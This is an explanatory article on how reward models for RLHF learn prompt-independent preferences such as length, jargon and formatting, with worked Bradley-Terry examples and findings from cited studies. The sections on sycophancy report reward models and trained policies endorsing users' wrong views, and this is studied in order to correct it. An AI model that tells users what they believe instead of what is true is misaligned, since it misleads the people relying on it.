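# Prompt-independent preferences in reward models: separating them from prompt-dependent reward, and the effect on generalisation

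## How a reward model learns from pairs, and where the prompt enters

A reward model takes a prompt (the text a user gives to a language model) and a response, and returns a number. Developers train it to predict which responses people prefer, so a higher number should mean a better answer to that prompt. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards responses that score well. The language model that developers train or steer in this way is called the policy. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to pick the best of several candidate answers (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*).

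Whether a response is good depends on the prompt. One line can answer a question about a date but is far too short for an essay. The usual training procedure does not force a reward model to take the prompt into account. The model can often pick the better response by learning what looks better whatever the user asked, such as greater length or neater formatting. Such a tendency, whether in people, data or a model, is a prompt-independent preference. Some of these preferences are reasonable, since garbled text is a poor answer to almost anything, but a model that relies on them too heavily will make mistakes when the prompt calls for something else. Several research groups have therefore tried to split the score into a part that depends on the response alone and a part that depends on the prompt and response together, hoping for reward models that stay accurate on unfamiliar data. This split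 is difficult partly because of the form of the training data.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair is one prompt with two responses. An annotator, who may be a person or another language model, marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Nobody writes down a score, so the training method has to turn choices into numbers. The standard device is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y^+$ for the chosen response, $y^-$ for the rejected one and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. The reward gap is

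$$\Delta r = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-),$$

and the model assumes that the probability of preferring $y^+$ is the logistic function of that gap:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta r}}.$$

The annotator has a 50% chance of picking $y^+$ when the gap is 0, 88% when it is 2, and 98% when it is 4. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that yields this formula. Each response has a fixed true value given its prompt, each annotator adds a personal bias to that value, and the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution.

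Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the average over all pairs of

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta r) = \log\left(1+e^{-\Delta r}\right).$$

Each pair pushes its own gap wider with strength $1-\sigma(\Delta r)$, which is 0.5 when the gap is 0, about 0.12 when it is 2 and about 0.02 when it is 4. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of models that answer in one quick pass, describes this as an implicit focus on hard examples. The drawback is that once a pair has a wide gap, for good reasons or bad, further training on that pair changes little.

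Developers usually adapt an existing language model to compute the score. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and builds an internal vector at each one. Developers replace the output layer that predicts the next token with a small network, often a single linear layer, that turns the last token's vector into one number. The prompt enters only as the first part of the input text, followed by the response, so the last token's vector can carry information about both. For a preference pair, the model runs twice, with the same prompt and a different response each time. This design allows the score to depend on the prompt in complex ways or hardly at all.

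### Four parts of a score

It helps to write the reward as a sum:

$$r(x,y) = m + a(x) + c(y) + i(x,y).$$

Here $m$ is the overall average score, a constant. The term $a(x)$ depends only on the prompt and shifts the scores of all its responses by the same amount, while $c(y)$ depends only on the response. The remainder is the interaction $i(x,y)$, which measures how well the response suits that particular prompt.

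An item from the test set that Malik and colleagues built illustrates the interaction. The prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The rejected responses are orderly accounts of the bombings' environmental effects, their influence on international relations, and American public opinion. Each would be a good answer to a different question, and a reader who saw only the responses would have little reason to reject them, so the reward model can penalise them only through $i(x,y)$.

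Substituting the sum into the reward gap gives

$$\Delta r = \left[c(y^+) - c(y^-)\right] + \left[i(x,y^+) - i(x,y^-)\right].$$

The constant and the prompt-only term cancel because both responses share them. Adding the same number to every score under one prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, so Bradley-Terry training does not determine $a(x)$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training a policy from preference pairs without a separate reward model, proves that two rewards differing only by a function of the prompt also lead to the same optimal policy under the usual RLHF objective.

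The undetermined $a(x)$ matters when comparing scores across prompts, though not when ranking responses to a single prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, study keeping the top 30% of a pool of responses to many prompts. A regression loss, which trains the model to reproduce human ratings, fixes $a(x)$ because it penalises any shift away from a prompt's average rating. In one experiment, they trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters on HelpSteer, a set of responses with human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, with and without a target for each prompt's average. The version without the target ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%), but the responses it kept from the pool had an average rating 0.118 points lower.

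That leaves $c$ and $i$. $c(y)$ is the prompt-free reward, the part of the score that depends only on the response. The prompt-related reward is the part that changes with the prompt when the response is fixed. Strictly, it includes $a(x)$, but $a(x)$ cancels within a pair, leaving only $i(x,y)$.

The loss depends only on the sum of the two brackets, so a unit of gap from $c$ lowers it as much as a unit from $i$. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds on this observation. Different training examples typically contain different responses, so a model can lower the loss by widening the gap in every pair without using the prompts. A good fit does not reveal such problems. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper on annotators who judge with limited attention, points out that a systematic taste for familiar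 formats or concise answers fits Bradley-Terry scores perfectly, though it may reverse the choice the same annotators would make on reflection.

### One prompt per response

Preference data could show how much of a gap comes from $c$ and how much from $i$ if the same two responses were compared under several prompts. A preference that persisted across prompts would point to $c$, and one that flipped would point to $i$. Ordinary preference data almost never have this form, because each pair of responses is typically sampled for one prompt and labelled once.

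Sun and colleagues contrast this with chatbot arenas, public contests in which people vote between the answers of competing language models. One arena compared 130 models in more than 1.7 million votes, so each model appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward modelling, the items compared are prompt-response combinations, and each typically appears in only one comparison, which makes $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ items. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistics, states that for comparisons to determine the scores up to one common constant, the graph that links compared items must be connected. A typical preference dataset consists of isolated pairs, with no links between responses to different prompts, so each pair has its own free constant $a(x)$.

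For example, suppose the prompt is "Explain how vaccines work", and the chosen response is long and the rejected one short. Model A puts the whole reward in the response term, with $c = +1$ for the long response, $c = -1$ for the short one, and no interaction. Model B has $c = 0$ for both and puts the same $+1$ and $-1$ in the interaction with this prompt. Both models have a gap of 2 and a loss of 0.127 on this pair, and the training data contain no other comparison that would distinguish them. If the prompt changes to "Explain how vaccines work in one sentence" and the responses stay the same, Model A still scores the long response higher by 2, but Model B might score the short one higher by 2, which is what the user wants.

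Whether a reward model learns to score the response alone or its suitability to the prompt therefore depends on what the network finds easy to learn. Sun and colleagues note that there are too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each combination of prompt and response. The model has to predict scores from features of the text, so its scores on new text depend on which features it has learned. It can measure length from the response alone, but to judge suitability it must relate the response to the prompt. It is therefore plausible that models often learn response-only features first, though the Bradley-Terry formula does not imply this.

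After training, a developer can test how the score behaves by giving the model any combination of prompt and response, including a response paired with a prompt from another example. Splitting the score into prompt-free and interaction parts still requires a convention. Suppose Model B favours the long response by 2 under the open request and the short one by 2 under the one-sentence request. If both requests are equally common, the average gap is 0, and the whole preference counts as interaction. If three requests in four are open, the same scores give a prompt-free gap of 1, and the interaction contributes $+1$ under the open request and $-3$ under the other.

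Statisticians know this problem from functional ANOVA, which splits a function into main effects and interactions. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that effects can be moved between main effects and interactions without changing any prediction, so one function can have several contradictory descriptions. The split becomes unique only after the analyst fixes a distribution over the inputs. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) notes the same dependence. Any figure for the "prompt-free" share of a reward therefore depends on which alternative prompts are chosen. Mao and colleagues make this choice through a definition based on mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another.

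The released reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested do depend on the prompt, although the loss permits a model that ignores it. They scored responses under their own prompts, prompts from other responses, and a generic instruction. The largest term in their fit was the match between a response and its own prompt, at 4 to 18 times the effect of the response itself. But both responses in an ordinary pair answer the same prompt. To the extent that both earn the same bonus for matching it, the bonus cancels in the reward gap, just as $a(x)$ does. A model can therefore be very sensitive to mismatched prompts and still rank two on-topic answers by their length.

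### What the training score can hide

Suppose that the chosen response is the longer one in 80% of the training pairs. Mao and colleagues built a dataset with this proportion from SHP, a collection of preferences taken from Reddit. Consider a reward model that knows nothing except which response is longer. It ranks 80% of the training pairs correctly. If it gives the longer response a fixed advantage $g$, its average loss is

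$$-0.8\log\sigma(g) - 0.2\log\sigma(-g),$$

which is lowest at $\sigma(g) = 0.8$, or $g = \log 4 \approx 1.39$. The loss there is 0.50, against 0.69 for a model that scores everything alike. So the length rule achieves a sizeable part of what training sets out to do, without reading a word of any prompt.

Testing on held-back pairs from the same data does not expose the length rule, because the chosen response is longer in 80% of those pairs too. On a balanced test, where the chosen response is longer half the time, the rule's accuracy drops to 50%. Its loss rises to 0.92, worse than the 0.69 of the model that scores every response the same, because the rule is confidently wrong on half the pairs. A second model, which judges whether the response suits the prompt, is right 75% of the time whatever the lengths. A developer who tested both models on held-back data would keep the length rule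 because it scores 80% there, even though the second model is more accurate on the balanced test.

This is why researchers report out-of-distribution accuracy, the share of preference pairs that a reward model ranks correctly on data from sources other than those of its training data. The measure is imperfect because accuracy can also fall when the subjects are unfamiliar or the new annotators have different standards. Also, if the test data happens to share the training data's bias, a model that relies on the length rule will still score well.

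The most common test in this research is RewardBench, which Nathan Lambert and colleagues published in 2024. It consists of pairs in four groups: chat, chat-hard, safety and reasoning. A model passes an item if it scores the chosen response above the rejected one, so guessing gets 50%. Mao and colleagues use it as their out-of-distribution test. In most groups of its successor, RewardBench 2, each item has one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, so results on the two tests are not interchangeable.

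Accuracy on pairs matters because developers go on to use the scores. The simplest use is best-of-N, in which the policy writes $N$ responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them as $r_1, \dots, r_N$, and the system returns the response with the highest score. The policy does not change. All $N$ candidates share a prompt, so $a(x)$ again cancels while $c(y)$ remains. If the reward model rewarded only length, the system would return the longest candidate. Malik and colleagues ran best-of-N with 16 candidates and 113 reward models on tasks that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with its average result on those tasks. The benchmark predicted results much less well in reinforcement learning, where performance dropped sharply if the reward model and the policy came from different base models.

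## Prompt-independent is not the same as spurious

A prompt-independent preference for long answers is an error only if longer answers are not in fact better, and the literature often runs the two matters together. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, point out that language researchers have used "spurious" for any correlation they find undesirable. It is more useful to call a feature spurious only if it predicts the labels in the training data but does not make a response better. Preferences then fall into four groups:

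| | Makes the response better | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| **Same for every prompt** | Fluent text, no slurs | Padding |
| **Changes with the prompt** | A correct answer to the question | Agreement with the user's stated opinion |

### Where the groups blur

Nearly every user wants fluent text without slurs, so a reward model can usually score both features correctly from the response alone. But a forum moderator may want a list of slurs to filter, and a language teacher may want a sentence full of mistakes. Joshi and colleagues' definition has the same problem with exceptions, because it counts a feature as spurious unless it is enough to determine the answer in every context. They admit that this may be too strict, since context can arguably change the effect of any feature in language.

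*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests how padding affects reward models' preferences on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A language model wrote correct solutions averaging 171 words, then padded them to an average of 477 without changing the mathematics. A reward model should therefore prefer the short and long versions to a wrong answer equally often, but none of the five tested did. The oldest favoured padding, while several newer ones penalised it, sometimes enough to rank a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. On these problems, a blanket preference for shorter answers is as spurious as one for longer answers.

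Correctness belongs mostly to the interaction $i(x,y)$, because "1889" is the right answer to some questions and not others. But some errors can be detected from the response alone. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives the example of an answer about autumn leaves which claims that trees release a special "autumn hormone". This claim is false whatever the prompt, so a reward model can penalise it through the response-only term $c(y)$.

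Showing that a preference tracks quality is harder than showing that it depends on the prompt. A developer can change the prompt and see whether the score changes, but judging quality requires a standard outside the reward model, and annotators' choices are an imperfect one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often rate responses without having a real opinion, or form one on the spot based on wording and presentation order. When they dropped the least consistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They expect this to be less of a problem when one response is clearly better, so the right-hand column of the table is more reliable for padded arithmetic than for political or emotional advice.

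### Sycophancy survives when response-only reward goes

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. A reward model can favour it only by using the prompt, because the user's view appears there. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that this makes sycophancy hard to fix by balancing the data. If annotators reward agreement with users on both sides of a dispute, the agreeable answer wins each time even though neither side's answer wins overall.

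A made-up example shows what would happen if a developer removed the whole prompt-free reward. One user thinks Canberra is the capital of Australia, and another thinks it is Sydney. The reward model gives $+1$ for a true answer and $-1$ for a false one, then adds 0.6 if the answer agrees with the user or subtracts 0.6 if it disagrees.

| Response | User thinks Canberra | User thinks Sydney | Average |
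|---|---|---|---|
| "It is Canberra" | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| "It is Sydney" | −1.6 | −0.4 | −1 |

The model is somewhat sycophantic but ranks the true answer first for both users. If the two prompts are equally common, the last column is the prompt-free reward. Subtracting it removes the reward for the true answer and leaves only the 0.6 for agreement, so the second user now gets the answer "Sydney". The subtraction would also remove any general preference for fluent text or against slurs, and that loss would probably matter for safety.

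The error is common in real reward models. Fein and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that a reward model got right, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The five models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 responses that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As $N$ grew, best-of-$N$ made the policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

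Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that targets the error itself. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if the response endorses the view in the prompt and 0 otherwise. On prompts that express a false view, they replace the reward with

$$r(x,y) - \lambda A(x,y),$$

where $\lambda$ is just large enough to stop training from making the policy more sycophantic than it was at the start. They prove that, of all the policies meeting that condition, the resulting one stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The correction needs a reliable detector of agreement, which has to read the prompt as well as the response.

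Removing $c(y)$ would also leave in place any preference for prompt-word overlap. Shinoda and colleagues measure this overlap as the share of a response's tokens that also occur in the prompt, so it varies with the prompt for the same response. They list it as a bias because language models trained on other tasks have used shared words as a shortcut. Its effect on reward models is less clear. One model with 2 billion parameters ranked 92.2% of pairs correctly when the better response had more overlap and 89.9% when it had less. A larger model showed the opposite pattern, ranking 79.5% correctly when the better response had more overlap and 82.5% when it had less. An answer that stays on the subject must also reuse some of the prompt's words, so not all of this preference is an error.

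### Length can be useful or spurious

Some prompts call for long answers, so a reward model's preference for length is partly prompt-dependent and partly prompt-independent. Fein and colleagues therefore accept some preference for length, as long as extra words alone do not make the model prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

Corrections based only on length cannot make this distinction. Shinoda and colleagues tested one that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. They used RM-Bench, a test in which the better answer has the more elaborate style on easy items and the plainer style on hard ones. For one reward model, the correction raised accuracy on hard items from 49.8% to 80.1% and lowered it on easy items from 88.4% to 59.6%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so the correction had mostly moved errors from hard items to easy ones.

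### A demographic cue in the prompt

A description of the user can also change the reward when it should not. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (October 2026) labelled 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described someone as black or white, or as female or male. The labels recorded whether the difference should affect the answer. It should not affect cooking instructions, but it should affect a request for notable female or male filmmakers. For advice before a blind date, they accept answers that take the difference into account and answers that do not. The same cue is therefore spurious under one prompt and useful under another.

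For the 1,737 pairs where the difference should not matter, they sampled 16 responses per prompt from a small language model. They scored each response under both prompts with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model, and kept only responses with no gendered or racial words to swap, so the two scores were for identical text. On average, the score was 0.243 higher under the white prompt than under the black one, and 0.236 higher under the male prompt than under the female one.

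Holding the response fixed cancels $c(y)$, so for race the difference is

$$r(x_w,y) - r(x_b,y) = \left[a(x_w)-a(x_b)\right] + \left[i(x_w,y)-i(x_b,y)\right],$$

where $x_w$ and $x_b$ are the white and black prompts. To separate the two brackets, Demir and colleagues grouped the responses by the prompt for which the language model had written them. Responses to the white prompt gained 0.331 from being scored under it, while responses to the black prompt gained only 0.153. The average of the two, about 0.24, is a constant shift in favour of the white prompt. Half the difference, about 0.09, is a bonus that a response earns under its own prompt. The gender figures were 0.379 and 0.088, which give a similar shift and a bonus of about 0.15.

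The shift does not affect group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training method that Demir and colleagues use. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards with one another, so the shift cancels, as $a(x)$ does in a preference pair.

The bonus does not cancel when two responses to the same prompt are compared. For a pair of responses, one written for each version of a prompt, switching from the black prompt to the white one changes the reward gap by $0.331-0.153=0.178$ on average. The corresponding change for gender is 0.291. By the Bradley-Terry formula, if two responses tie under one prompt, one of them would be preferred under the other prompt about 54% of the time for race and 57% for gender. These effects are small, but GRPO reinforces them repeatedly, and so trains the policy to answer the two groups differently on questions where the group is irrelevant.

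In the training runs, ordinary GRPO made the policy more helpful but widened the differences between groups on a test of yes/no decisions. The most successful remedy in open-ended answers scored the responses to both prompts under the same prompt, after swapping words such as "he" and "she", and penalised any gap in average reward. This slowed the growth of the bias but did not stop it. The scoring experiment covered only one reward model, so the sizes of the shift and bonus may differ for other reward models.

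### Counterfactual invariance

The requirement that a model should ignore an irrelevant cue has a formal version from Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let $f$ be a predictor that reads a text $X$, and let $Z$ be a property that should not affect the prediction. Write $X(z)$ for the text as it would have been if $Z$ had taken the value $z$. The predictor is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

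$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

Ordinary data do not contain both versions of a text, so Veitch and colleagues derive statistical conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy and penalise violations during training. The right condition depends on how the data were produced. When the label shapes the text, as when a film critic writes a review to explain a star rating, predictions must be independent of $Z$ among texts with the same label. When the text leads to the label and some outside factor influences both $Z$ and the label, predictions must be independent of $Z$ across all texts. Preference data look more like the second case, since annotators read the responses before choosing. In one experiment on product reviews, the wrong penalty made the predictor more sensitive to $Z$.

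Under certain conditions, the invariant predictor that does best on the training data remains the best invariant predictor when the link between $Z$ and the label changes. The causal structure and the overall frequency of each label must stay the same. If the text leads to the label, the association with $Z$ must also be purely spurious, meaning that $Z$ and the part of the text unaffected by $Z$ together contain all the information the text provides about the label. If an outside factor creates the association, its effect must add to that of the text.

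The guarantee compares invariant predictors only with each other, so a predictor that uses $Z$ may still do better everywhere. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer, more detailed review, which readers then find more helpful. A predictor invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the extra detail too. A reward model made invariant to length would likewise ignore any real content that came with the extra length.

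Correlations are not enough to determine what should count as $Z$. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows this with toy restaurant reviews. If 80% of pizza reviews are positive, "pizza" predicts a positive label, though replacing it with "sushi" would not change any reviewer's verdict. Conversely, if negation appears in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label by itself, yet changing either one reverses the verdict. Length can behave like negation. Even if the longer answer wins half the time overall, length may help an answer to an essay prompt and hurt an answer to a request for one sentence. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task.

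A good predictor has to pass two kinds of test. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant and check that the prediction stays the same, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should reverse the prediction. A reward model that ignored length would pass an invariance test that pads the response, but could fail a sensitivity test that adds "in one sentence" to the prompt.

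### When removing a feature lowers accuracy

Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of removing a feature that matters only in context. A language model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Word overlap does not determine the answer, but changing a shared word often changes it. When they erased information about overlap from the model's internal vectors, accuracy fell sharply on the examples where overlap was misleading. Erasing information about a planted "!!", which had nothing to do with meaning, made little difference.

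Removing a feature can reduce accuracy even when the feature adds no information. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) proves this for noiseless linear regression with fewer training examples than features. It assumes that, among the weights that fit the data exactly, training finds those with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose the target is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$ and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, so $s=1$ and $y=2$.

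Without $s$, the smallest-weight solution is $\hat y = 2z_1$. With $s$, it is $\hat y = z_1 + s$, which equals $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The training data contain no information about $z_2$, whose true weight is 2. Using $s$ changes the model's estimate of that weight from 0 to $\alpha$, which makes the model more accurate when $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4 and less accurate outside that range. In general, removing a spurious feature hurts accuracy when the feature's relationship with the target has the same direction in the parts of the feature space that training missed as in the parts it covered, provided the model's weight on the feature is not too large. Khani and Liang also prove that balancing the data so that $s$ and $y$ are independent does not determine whether removing $s$ will help. With two spurious features, removing one can increase the model's reliance on the other.

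Khani and Liang found that removing the spurious feature $s$ slightly lowered the average accuracy of neural networks and other classifiers on three datasets, from 92.7% to 92.1% on digits, from 83.5% to 82.5% on celebrity photographs and from 90.1% to 89.0% on toxic comments. The effect varied widely between groups. The photograph model had to detect lipstick, and the spurious feature was earrings. Removing it raised accuracy from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings and no lipstick, but lowered it from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both. Whether removal helps therefore depends on which people the model is used on. More training data narrowed the accuracy gap on the digits. On the digits and photographs, Khani and Liang recovered most of the lost accuracy by training the model without $s$ to imitate the original model on unlabelled examples.

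Reward models are not smallest-weight linear regressions, so the proof does not carry over directly, and any harm from removing a feature has to be measured separately for each feature. Fein and colleagues removed the direction in a reward model's last internal vector that separates padded from concise answers. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, while best-of-N accuracy on new GSM8K problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Using the same technique on sycophancy, they could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without trade-offs such as less agreement with users who were right.

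## How response-only preferences pass from data into the model

A reward model's response-only preferences can come from the annotators, from how the dataset was assembled, or from the language model that the reward model was built from. Training can then strengthen these preferences. Researchers have studied this process most closely for length, because policies trained with RLHF kept writing longer answers.

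### Length in early RLHF

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and policies with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. They trained the policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. The WebGPT dataset contains people's choices between long answers to questions. Stack ranks answers on technical forums by upvotes. RLCD contains dialogues in which a language model wrote both responses, one of them after being told to be unhelpful.

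| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response wins | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, they sorted the outputs into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bin. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among outputs of similar length. That estimate rests on few outputs, because the policy's answers had grown so much that few bins held outputs from both before and after PPO. In a second run, which kept the policy closer to its starting point, the share was 15%. The figure for Stack may be higher partly because answers there were already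 close to the maximum length before training and had little room to grow.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded outputs only for being close to a target length. Simulated judges, built from OpenAI's language models, preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the real reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% for the length formula and 63% for the reward model. The judges may have favoured longer answers, but they didn't judge by length alone. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer answers than the formula-trained policy did, but won only 48% of the time.

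The labels favour length much less than the reward models do. On WebGPT, the longer answer wins only 55.7% of pairs, yet length correlates at 0.72 with the reward. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each length difference. On WebGPT the correlation vanished, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above guessing. The original model had therefore probably learned little besides length, though the balanced one also had less training data. On Stack the correlation vanished too, and accuracy stayed at 61.9%. On RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, possibly because the helpful style in RLCD tends to come with longer text, so a model that rewards the style still rewards length.

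### Tastes that people share and tastes that models add

To distinguish a human preference from one that the model has amplified, researchers need people and models to judge the same pairs of responses, and each pair should differ in only one feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote a response to strengthen one feature, for example by replacing plain words with technical ones. It then rewrote the result to undo that change, so that both versions in the pair were rewrites and any side effects of rewriting would largely cancel. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority vote determined the human preference. Four reward models, all trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork collection (about 80,000 preference pairs drawn from existing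 datasets), scored the same pairs.

Across the five features, the reward models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The features differ a great deal, however:

- **List formatting** is mostly a shared taste. The reward models preferred the formatted version 89.5% of the time, but people did so about as often, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs.
- **Jargon and vagueness** are where the models depart from people. They favoured both features far more often than people did, and disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs.
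- **Sycophancy** shows why overall rates can mislead. The reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, yet disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs. Two coin flips would disagree on 50%, so the similar rates hide very different choices.

The training data contain weaker versions of some of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one response used list formatting, the formatted one was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, where nothing else changed, the five features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and a clear positive correlation with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

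Confounding is one way a 54.4% tendency could become a strong preference. In ordinary data, jargon may come with real expertise, so people who choose the expert answer also choose its jargon. When a rewrite adds jargon without expertise, people no longer prefer the result, but a reward model that has learned to score the jargon itself still rates it higher.

The other is arithmetic. Suppose a reward model learns the 54.4% tendency exactly and other differences balance out. By the Bradley-Terry formula, jargon then adds $\log(0.544/0.456) \approx 0.18$ to a response's score, which a modest difference in substance would outweigh. But if two responses differ only in jargon, the model ranks the one with jargon first every time, whereas people would still split 54 to 46. Bharadwaj and colleagues count which response scores higher, not by how much, so some of the amplification they report could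 come from this ranking effect, which still matters in practice because best-of-N also uses only the order of the scores.

### How much the opening gives away

If surface features predict the labels well, a reward model should not need to read whole responses. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, tested this by cutting the end off both responses in every training pair. They trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on the Skywork collection and measured its accuracy on RewardBench:

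| Share of each response kept | All | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 70.00% | 69.92% |

Although this row starts flat, accuracy changed sharply in two groups between full responses and the 40% cut. It fell from 80.7% to 70.4% on chat and rose from 70.4% to 81.0% on reasoning. Results with other training data were mixed. With UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 71.9% at the 40% cut. With a third dataset, it rose from 66.0% to 69.7%, again because accuracy on reasoning rose sharply.

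The truncation experiment shows that a reward model can reach its usual benchmark score without learning from most of the response text it is supposed to judge, including any mistakes in the later steps of an argument. It doesn't show whether the model uses the prompt, because the truncated pairs still contain the whole prompt and the opening of a response often contains the answer. Qi and colleagues give the example of a question about whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, where the first sentence of the response gives the answer and a reward model would need the question to judge it. Cutting both responses to 40% also keeps the ratio of their lengths the same, so a model can still rely on length. Finding out whether a model uses the prompt requires tests that change the prompt.

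### Why easy features get ahead

The Bradley-Terry loss helps to explain how a weak pattern in the labels can dominate a reward model. Write $\theta$ for the network's adjustable weights. For one pair, the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\left(1-\sigma(\Delta r)\right)\left[\nabla_\theta r(x,y^+) - \nabla_\theta r(x,y^-)\right].$$

The first factor scales each pair's update and shrinks as the gap widens, while the square bracket sets the update's direction. At the start of training, the first factor is at about half its maximum for every pair. If longer responses usually win, the same change of weights helps on most pairs, so their updates towards favouring length add up. Learning whether a response suits its prompt is harder because the useful change differs from prompt to prompt, so what the model learns from one pair carries over less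 easily to the next.

A made-up example puts numbers on this. Suppose that in the first training pairs the chosen response is both longer and better suited to the prompt, and that the network's last vector represents length three times as strongly as suitability. Let $u$ and $v$ be the weights on the two signals, both starting at 0. The gap is

$$\Delta r = 3u + v.$$

Each training step raises $u$ three times as much as $v$, and $u$ also counts three times as much in the gap, so length contributes nine times as much as suitability. When the gap reaches 3, length accounts for 2.7 of it and suitability for 0.3. The push is then $1-\sigma(3) \approx 0.047$, about a tenth of what it was at the start. The model ranks these pairs correctly, but it now learns very little from them about what the prompt asked for.

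Now suppose a user asks for one sentence, and the annotator chooses the short response. Length contributes −2.7 and suitability +0.3, so the gap is −2.4 and the model confidently favours the wrong response. This pair pushes on the weights with a strength of 0.92, about 19 times as hard as one of the earlier pairs. If such exceptions make up about 5% of the data, they cancel the other pairs' push towards a higher weight on length. The weight on length keeps growing if there are fewer exceptions and starts to shrink if there are more. The weight on suitability rises in either case.

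So an easy feature delays learning about the prompt but does not necessarily prevent it. How much the delay matters depends on how many exceptions the data contain and how long training lasts. Malik and colleagues note that developers have usually trained reward models for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. In their experiments, a second pass sometimes helped, but they did not test whether it helped because the models learned to use the prompt better.

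Singhal and colleagues looked for the effect of easy features in real training runs. They recorded the reward gap on each training pair over several passes, grouped the pairs by average gap, and checked how often the chosen response in each group was the longer one. This happened more often in groups with higher gaps, while the chosen response was usually the shorter one where the model was confidently wrong. These results fit the example well, but saturation cannot explain why the model failed to learn from most of the pairs. Their gaps were near 0, so they were still pushing at close to half strength. Noisy or contradictory labels might explain the failure, since pushes in opposite directions cancel, and so might pairs whose two responses are so alike that the square bracket is close to zero. The saturation argument follows from the loss function, but none of these studies measured how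 much of a real model's bias it accounts for.

### What the model memorises

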